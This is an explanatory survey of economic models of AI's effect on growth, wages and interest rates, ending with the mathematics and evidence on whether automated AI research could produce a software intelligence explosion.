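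Ten per cent is more than double the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's paper. If firms used AI for 10% of tasks, and saved as much on each as he assumed, his formula would give a productivity gain of 1.4%. That is still small, so he can expect both serious disruption to jobs and very little extra growth without contradicting himself.

US data so far are compatible with his estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But it is too early to tell from these data who is right, because the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues hardly differ before 2028.

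### Where the forecasting groups depart from academic practice

Acemoglu has to assume how many tasks AI will take on, while GATE calculates it from spending on chips and research. Korinek and colleagues follow the usual academic practice of setting AI's progress outside the model. The share of tasks that AI affects rises along an S-shaped curve that users choose. This avoids many doubtful engineering assumptions, but a boom in chip spending can't bring automation forward in their model.

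GATE assumes full automation, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, assume that human judgement will remain essential to research for at least the next ten years or so. They say explosive growth would be trivial to produce in a model like theirs, and rule it out "as a disciplining device". They would already consider a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational. Their caution is reasonable, given how rarely long-run growth rates have changed, but a model that excludes explosive growth by design is no evidence against it. Nor is GATE evidence for explosive growth, since it assumes the full automation that would produce it.

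The two sides also rely on different evidence. Acemoglu's 27% saving was measured in experiments with real workers, but they used AI systems that are now several generations old. Epoch AI based GATE's automation thresholds partly on the growth trend of the largest training runs. Forecasters can update that trend every few months, but they have to guess how many tasks a given amount of effective compute will automate. Nobody has measured this relationship, and the *GATE* paper acknowledges that there is still very little evidence for it.

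GATE simulates a dated path, so events can prove it wrong, as they are doing with its 2027 growth figure. Economic theorists more often look for results that hold in any year and for a wide range of parameter values. Korinek and colleagues do both, simulating paths to 2030 and working out the conditions under which AI would lower the average wage. The wage falls if automation saves little on each task and the supply of capital hardly responds to higher returns, because labour then loses tasks to machines without gaining much from cheaper production. This result has no date by which events could refute it, but other researchers can use it to decide which two quantities to measure.

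Another difference is that a planner makes the decisions in GATE to maximise welfare, while firms and workers in most academic models respond to prices. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in 2030 would be 5.5% higher than without AI if investors supplied unlimited capital at an unchanged return. Under their more realistic assumption about the supply of capital, the wage is only 1.9% higher because the owners of capital take much of the gain. This calculation isn't possible in GATE, which has neither wages nor returns to capital.

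The groups also publish differently. Epoch AI put GATE online and commissioned Golub's and Greenblatt's reviews itself. Acemoglu's paper went to a journal, *Economic Policy*, where an editor can refuse to publish until the author has dealt with the referees' objections. Epoch's reviewers could not hold up publication, but anyone can read their criticisms, whereas journals usually keep referees' reports private. Golub also saw some value in writing down even controversial equations, as "a starting point to argue about". Interactive tools are no longer unique to the forecasting groups, now that MIT has its calculator and Anthropic has put an interactive version of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios online.

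### What each kind of model leaves out

The forecasting groups' models usually have a fixed list of tasks, which AI automates until none are left. In earlier work, Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo stressed that automation has also created new work for people. Korinek and colleagues include this as the ratio of new human tasks to automated ones. In their model, the ratio has almost no effect on productivity but a large effect on workers' share of income.

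The academic models are most useful for studying distribution. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. A planner who cares only about a typical household would see a richer country but miss these distributional effects.

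Slow adoption explains much of the difference in growth. Even in the extreme scenario, firms use AI for only 60% of the work it could affect, while GATE and the Full Takeoff Model leave out slow adoption. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the academic assumption of slow adoption is much closer to what has happened so far.

Both mainstream models and those built by AI forecasting groups are weak on market power. A company with few rivals might charge customers most of what its AI saves them, or keep its best model to itself. Economists have well-developed theories of such behaviour, but Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, and GATE does not model companies.

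Most academic models leave out the economics of developing and running AI. Korinek and colleagues, for example, treat a data centre as the same kind of capital as a warehouse. Unlike GATE, they don't distinguish hardware progress from software progress, or training a model from running it, so they can't calculate what a given improvement in AI would cost.

They also leave out most of the feedback from AI to research. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI. If AI raises GDP by 5%, research spending also rises by 5%, and annual productivity growth goes from 1% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate.

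Acemoglu excludes AI's effect on science because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues see this as the main reason Acemoglu and Charles Jones differ so much on AI's potential. Acemoglu asks how much AI can save on existing tasks, while Jones has asked what would happen if machines produced new ideas. Jones has used growth of 10% a year as an example of what might follow, but as a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

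Acemoglu's reason for excluding science looks weaker in 2026, now that AI is solving major problems in mathematics, but faster discovery may take a long time to raise output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect growth of perhaps 4% to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years and consider anything above 10% extremely unlikely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how economies respond to AI rather than what AI can do.

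### Academic models with similar ingredients

Some academics have built models similar to the forecasting groups'. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into very small tasks of differing complexity and let machines take on increasingly complex ones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is the point at which machines can do them all. Korinek assumes that "what our brain does is computation" (slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, 2024), and Cotra's estimates rest on the same idea.

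Korinek and Suh's results are mainly about wages, which depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds up capital, leaving too many workers for the remaining tasks and too little capital for them to work with. They find that AI could soften this fall by speeding up productivity growth, but that a shortage of something that can't be produced, such as land, would make it worse.

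The climate model DICE-AI has even more in common with GATE. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE, the best-known integrated assessment model in climate economics. A planner decides how much to invest in AI, which speeds up productivity growth and automates more tasks. AI also helps people adapt to a warmer climate and makes the rest of the economy slightly less polluting, but its data centres use a lot of energy, and a richer economy emits more.

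Ye and colleagues simulate two paths for AI to 2100. Without AI, growth in income per person would slow to 1.8% a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. If it resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1%. With today's weak climate policies, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 on the slower path and 0.8°C on the faster one. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic benefits on the slower path and a quarter on the faster one.

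On the faster path, the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 under weak climate policies, and 12.7% if warming has to stay below 2°C, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the return on AI. GATE's planner invests 20% in the first year. Ye and colleagues describe their faster path as "explosive", although its 4.1% growth is less than a seventh of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu require. They chose both paths to match the effect of earlier technologies on growth, so their planner cannot invest in a technology that could replace all human work.

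## What could keep full automation from producing explosive growth?

For most of history, the workforce grew with output. Higher output fed more people, who produced more goods and ideas, and growth sped up over thousands of years. This link broke in the late 19th century, when parents in richer countries began having fewer children. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, attributes the steady growth of modern economies to that break. If AI could do every job, the workforce would again grow with output, as the stock of machines does now.

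Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would grow if an economy had twice as many workers, machines and buildings. It could produce twice as much by setting up a second copy of everything, a property economists call constant returns to scale. Its researchers would also have twice the resources. The returns to research, r, are about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling the research input eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Output therefore rises to about 2.5 times its old level.

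If doubling the stock of workers and machines makes output 2.5 times as large, and people keep investing the same share of output, investment also becomes 2.5 times as large. The stock then grows 25% faster, so each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, the second would take eight and the third a little over six, and an endless series of doublings would fit into about 50 years. Some resource would run out before then, but growth could already be extremely fast.

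Perfect copying isn't necessary. If doubling everything that investment can add to multiplies output by 2^d, growth accelerates whenever

d + r > 1

Growth accelerates when r and d sum to more than 1, so with r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68. Today investment can add capital but not workers, so d is about 0.35 and the sum is about 0.67, too low for growth to accelerate. If full automation let investment add labour too, d would rise close to 1.

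Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose technology stands still and people invest a share s of output. Growth still exceeds 30% a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At the chip prices used in the calculation, hardware that performs as many operations as a human brain costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output is enough. But some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times higher, and the economy would then have to invest all of its output. Chip prices have been halving every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

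Third, they argue that even partial automation could raise output many times over, as in the earlier example of ceilings on output. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments because the increase could take many decades.

### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Verdict | Main reason for the verdict |
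|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The economic and military gains from AI are too tempting |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land nearly a hundredfold |
| Automation takes too long | Unlikely | Even the slowest plausible takeoff lasts 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
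| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in GDP have mostly been small and unbiased |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap digital workers could raise growth without it |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | This probably applies to only 5% to 10% of tasks |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
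| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

Erdil and Besiroglu rely partly on history to argue that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by stopping skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, but smugglers got both out anyway. However, a spinning machine was much easier to copy than an advanced AI chip is, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could police very large training runs for some time.

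They are also quick to dismiss the possibility of new bottlenecks. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing with output. From that record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure, partly because China grew by 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years. But 30% growth would still be twice China's best rate, and using a hundred times as much land would allow only about 17 years of growth at 30%.

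Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Davidson tentatively said 30% in 2021. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. Their two estimates are consistent only if they consider such automation almost certain.

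Nine independent objections, each with only a 7% or 8% chance of succeeding, would be enough to bring the odds of explosive growth down to about even. Erdil and Besiroglu don't treat the objections as independent, because AI's ability to get around several of these obstacles could depend on how good intelligence turns out to be at solving problems.

### Weak links

Growth theorists in universities mostly accept this reasoning for an economy in which machines do everything, but they doubt that machines will do so soon. In the weak-link model of Aghion and colleagues, growth can explode if AI takes over all tasks in production and research. If a few essential tasks are not automated, growth can stay modest even when automation is nearly complete. In their model, automating research tasks faster has the same effect as faster population growth, which in semi-endogenous theory means higher but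 steady growth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to quantify that model, which Jones co-wrote. It argues that automation has mattered because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. It estimates that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

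They got the automation figures by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. But if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Their simulations of the future assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. In the slower scenario, machines keep improving as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster scenario, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040.

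Growth after that depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do them all, income in the faster scenario becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Their examples of work that could stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their model, full automation would cause explosive growth, but weak links delay or prevent full automation.

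The slower scenario is also closer to an explosion than its growth path suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas, automation and output in one number, and growth explodes if that number reaches 1. In the slower scenario it is 0.95, which implies growth would settle at 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. An elasticity of 0.5 with the same pace of automation would raise the number to about 1.3, according to their approximate formula.

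These results are preliminary. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues cite, output is only 4% above its trend after 20 years. For the fastest scenario, the March draft gives 9.6% growth in 2040, while *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor, gives 13%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of a belief that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

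The speed of automation may matter more than the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity below about a third implausibly low, and Jones and Tonetti's is just below that. If machines did 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the other 10%, output could rise about 2,000-fold at an elasticity of 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu prefer for consumers' tastes, and 27-fold at 0.3. Even the 27-fold rise would count as explosive growth if it happened within 12 years. A low elasticity therefore prevents explosive growth only if automation is slow, machines are scarce or workers can't move to the remaining tasks.

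Jones and Tonetti's simplest examples assume that workers displaced by AI don't move to other tasks. They find that output would rise by less than 20% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 50%. Even that is a modest gain from infinite productivity, because nothing in the example expands the work that buildings and machines already do.

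### What is the elasticity between tasks?

Without direct measurements, both sides start from estimates of how easily capital can replace labour, as GATE's developers did. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same published range as GATE, 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite another review, with an average of 0.3, and two recent studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can use more machines on the tasks machines already do or give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but the elasticity between tasks includes only the first, so it could be much lower than a measured value of 0.6. This is a good argument for choosing a lower number than Erdil and Besiroglu's, but it doesn't show how much lower.

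The other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, it is probably a poor substitute for everything else. But the share also rises as computers take over more tasks, so its fall supports an elasticity of substitution below one without showing whether it is 0.3 or 0.8.

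The choice of elasticity affects Jones's own results. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also considers infinite automation of cognitive work, and according to Agrawal and colleagues, the gain there is 50%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with less than 20% at 0.3.

Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution may also be a poor guide to full automation. They come from fairly small changes in wages and the cost of machines, while full automation could make some tasks thousands of times cheaper than others. The models assume the elasticity stays the same over that whole range, which has not been tested in any economy. If firms automate the most replaceable tasks first, the remaining ones could be harder to do without, in which case the elasticity would fall.

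It could also rise. Jones and Tonetti's list contains only tasks that have always existed, such as tilling soil, and progress consists of finding better ways to do them. But a very capable AI might redesign a product or a business so that it no longer needs the difficult task. We could learn little about this from past data, because people have had less reason to design work to be done without people.

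### What interest rates can show

Investors' expectations offer a test that doesn't require knowing the elasticity. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

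In the standard theory, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by η points, where η is the same measure GATE uses of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. At GATE's value of 1.45, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 40 points. Chow and colleagues support the link with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates over 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

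In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. By then, economists also disagreed about whether rates should rise at all.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labour when it arrives, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates could reach 10% to 16%. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

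In a 2026 paper, Wachter and Wachter estimate that technology companies' spending on AI implies future growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of uncertainty. Because uncertainty makes people want safe assets, the safe interest rate in their model rises by only half a percentage point. If they are right, investors could expect growth of more than three times the usual rate with little sign of it in bond markets.

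The bond market's reaction to AI news doesn't fit the original theory either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

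In the simplest model, this means an average release made investors expect either 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. If the growth effects of all 30 releases had lasted, they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is most of the normal growth in income per person. It's hard to believe that better AI made investors that pessimistic about growth.

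Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or the people who set bond prices may expect to lose out. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author propose another explanation, that AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Low interest rates are still some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but that evidence is much weaker than it seemed in 2023.

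### Nordhaus's warning signs

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked in past data for signs of an approaching economic singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. In his model, this can happen if computers replace other inputs well enough. Such an economy should show warning signs, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Chow and colleagues point out that his tests depend on one specific set of assumptions.

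Newer figures allow a rough update of some of Nordhaus's tests. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as his model would predict. But most of that rise came before generative AI, and capital's share can also rise because companies face less competition. Productivity growth has picked up recently, though Federal Reserve staff found little sign that AI was responsible. Investment in computing has doubled as a share of US GDP, but the income share of computers fell for most of the past 25 years.

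These mixed signs don't rule out explosive growth later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so checks of this kind could give very little warning.

### Would GDP show it?

Official statistics might also understate explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think errors large enough to hide it are unlikely. Statistical agencies are slow to include new products, but counting free online content would have raised measured US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

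AI output is harder to measure because its quality improves so quickly. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that businesses spend about $250 billion a year on AI computing (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI*, 2026). They find that quality-adjusted US AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). Better algorithms account for the largest share of this growth, and national accounts were not designed to track them.

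Even with perfect adjustment for quality, measured growth would depend on which year's prices are used. Suppose people spend 1% of their money on AI in two successive years, get 21 times as much for it in the second, and buy the same amount of everything else. Output rises by 20% at the first year's prices but by only about 1% at the second year's. US statisticians average the two methods over short intervals and compound the results, which would give roughly 3%. Abundant AI can therefore add little to measured growth if people spend a small share of their money on it.

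The shortfall that Juniewicz, Trammell and colleagues found in US growth figures has a simpler cause, the way the statistics treat AI chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad for $40,000. The buyer builds it into a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000. GDP includes the $50,000 as US investment, then subtracts the same amount as an import, leaving zero. But Nvidia added $30,000 of that value in the United States, and this should count as an export. It isn't recorded as one because the chip isn't shipped from the United States and no foreign company pays for the design.

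Most companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone and sells it to an American, only the amount Apple paid the manufacturer counts as an import, so Apple's markup stays in US GDP. Taiwan's statistics exclude Nvidia's markup, as international guidelines require, so the markup is also missing from world output. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch that customs forms don't contain the information needed to count such sales.

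Epoch's estimate of 0.3 percentage points uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a proxy for the missing value. Official growth in the latest quarter was only 1.5%. Epoch's projection of almost 2 points by 2028 assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, which is far from certain.

An error of 2 percentage points couldn't hide 30% growth, but even an error of 0.3 points would be more than half the acceleration that Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario produces by 2075. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, does include Nvidia's profits. But it has larger problems, such as income that people don't report to tax authorities, and in early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP.

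## Could AI software improve itself ever faster without more chips?

A laboratory can run better AI software almost at once on the chips it already has, whereas explosive growth in the whole economy would require new factories, power stations and robots. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement would give the laboratory more or better researchers to look for the next one. Forethought calls runaway progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

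Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine a laboratory with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in a month and a half, and later doublings are shorter still. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

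### The condition for acceleration

The idea equation gives the same dividing line. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the fixed stock of chips. If AI does all the research, the research input is C × A, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out. The equation becomes

rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

With δ and C fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if r (λ/β) is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

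Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. The outcome then depends on β:

| β | r | Length of each doubling | Improvement after 5 years | Time to a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times the last | 11,000-fold | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times the last | 59-fold | 11 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | same as the last | 32-fold | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 times the last | 16-fold | 100 years |

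When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about the whole economy. The doublings end after about 15 years if β is 0.5, and after a little over 5 years if β is 0.3. All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so they would halve if it took six months instead of 12.

After five years, software with an r of 1.2 is less than twice as good as software with an r of exactly 1, so someone watching the early years of an explosion could easily mistake it for steady growth.

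r settles whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Eth and Davidson's numerical examples leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the series would then end after about nine years instead of 15.

Not every paper defines r the same way. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on A in the equation above. The threshold is still 1, but at λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the usual r is 2. Cunningham and colleagues don't use r. They add up the effects that better software has on further progress, directly and through the AI systems it improves, and ask whether the total elasticity is above 1. In the simplest case, this total is also 1 + λ − β.

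### What infinity means here

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes software will become infinitely good. Exponential growth describes a young population well even though every population eventually runs short of resources. A curve that goes to infinity can likewise fit the early part of a process that later levels off. The useful question is how far software can improve before the curve stops fitting. Capping software at a million times its starting level would barely change the first five years in the table.

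The prediction that growth goes to infinity in finite time also depends on the form of the equation. If each doubling of A raised the growth rate by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the doubling times would shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so software would improve faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. The usual equation can't produce this kind of growth, and Ord thinks modellers have neglected it. Ord also points out that growth can't go to infinity in finite time unless the time needed for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

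Ord also complains that these models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, but not of intelligence. As A rises, the laboratory gets more researchers of the same ability. The results are therefore something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer.

Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a year. They roughly estimate that leading AI systems have recently improved by a similar amount each year from software and chips together. With an r of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and under 8 days.

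### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for AI systems that do all the research. Economists estimate it from periods when people did the work, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Erdil and colleagues did this for five kinds of software:

| Field | Period | Progress in efficiency | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
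| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | grew 55% a year | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

(Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and here efficiency means how little experience it needs. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits. The range for chess is calculated from the published standard error.)

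Only chess has detailed data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish. The estimate of r for Stockfish is below 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day, which reflects computing power at least as much as human work. The estimate also depends on the method. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing gives an r of 2.4, three times the estimate from the fuller statistical model.

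For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single figure for progress over the whole period, which they combined with the number of people who had published papers on the subject and with deliberately vague starting assumptions. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is particularly shaky. It is based on a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years. SAT solvers are also the only field in the table whose whole range lies above 1.

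Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research, again measuring effort by the number of published authors. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Ho also co-wrote the earlier survey, so the two sets of estimates share a method and some of its weaknesses.

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They give the most weight to the estimate for computer vision because it uses the same kind of neural network as modern AI, while SAT solvers and linear programming mostly don't. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In one study, the median algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of around 4.

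Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. They think that counting later improvements such as fine-tuning and tools, which combine with better training methods, could raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, as well as more efficient versions of old ones, could plausibly double it again. The first adjustment draws on an informal estimate by Anthropic that such later improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms.

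These adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.4 and the threshold, and they rest mostly on judgement. They also count more kinds of progress without counting the research effort behind them. An estimate that includes improvements from fine-tuning should also count the people working on fine-tuning as research input. Their number has probably grown faster than the number of AI researchers overall, so including them would cancel at least part of the upward adjustment.

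### Measuring the wrong kind of progress

Acceleration depends on how efficiently AI runs, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. The estimates of r for AI, however, are based on training efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that the two improve at similar rates, citing OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed for image-recognition software halved every 15 months for running it and every 16 months for training it.

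Even if they do, more efficient training gives a laboratory better AI systems instead of more of them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. To put this into the equation, a modeller has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The assumed rise could be too low, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

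The historical data also come from years when laboratories were rapidly adding chips. If extra computing power made some of the software improvements possible, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Another problem is that laboratories choose how much data and computing power to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines an influential 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which estimates progress in language models from their sizes, training data, dates and performance. The method in the 2024 paper assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year.

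If laboratories with poor algorithms compensate by using more data, estimates of algorithmic progress come out too high. These laboratories' models perform no better than their rivals' despite the extra data, so data appears less useful than it is, and much of the improvement that came from larger datasets over the years is attributed to better algorithms. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data, the estimates come out too low. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of progress is 45% a year, a moderate correlation of the first kind produces an estimate of 93%, and an equally strong correlation of the second kind produces an estimate of 16.5%.

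Whitfill can't say for certain which applies, but in experiments that hold the algorithm constant, performance responds about nine times as strongly to extra data as the 2024 paper estimates. Taken at face value, this means the paper overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

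If efficiency had really grown only a ninth as fast as estimated, even an r of 4 would fall to about 0.4. The factor of nine applies to one dataset on language models and may not hold for computer vision. But Whitfill argues that the same problem affects almost every estimate based on models that laboratories chose to train, and that experiments that randomly assign algorithms or computing power would avoid it.

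On this evidence, r could plausibly be above or below 1. Most central estimates for AI are above 1, so acceleration with fixed chips is a serious possibility, but none of the data come from the conditions in which that acceleration would have to happen.

### How fast would it go?

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. They start from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Averaging across the three areas of research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

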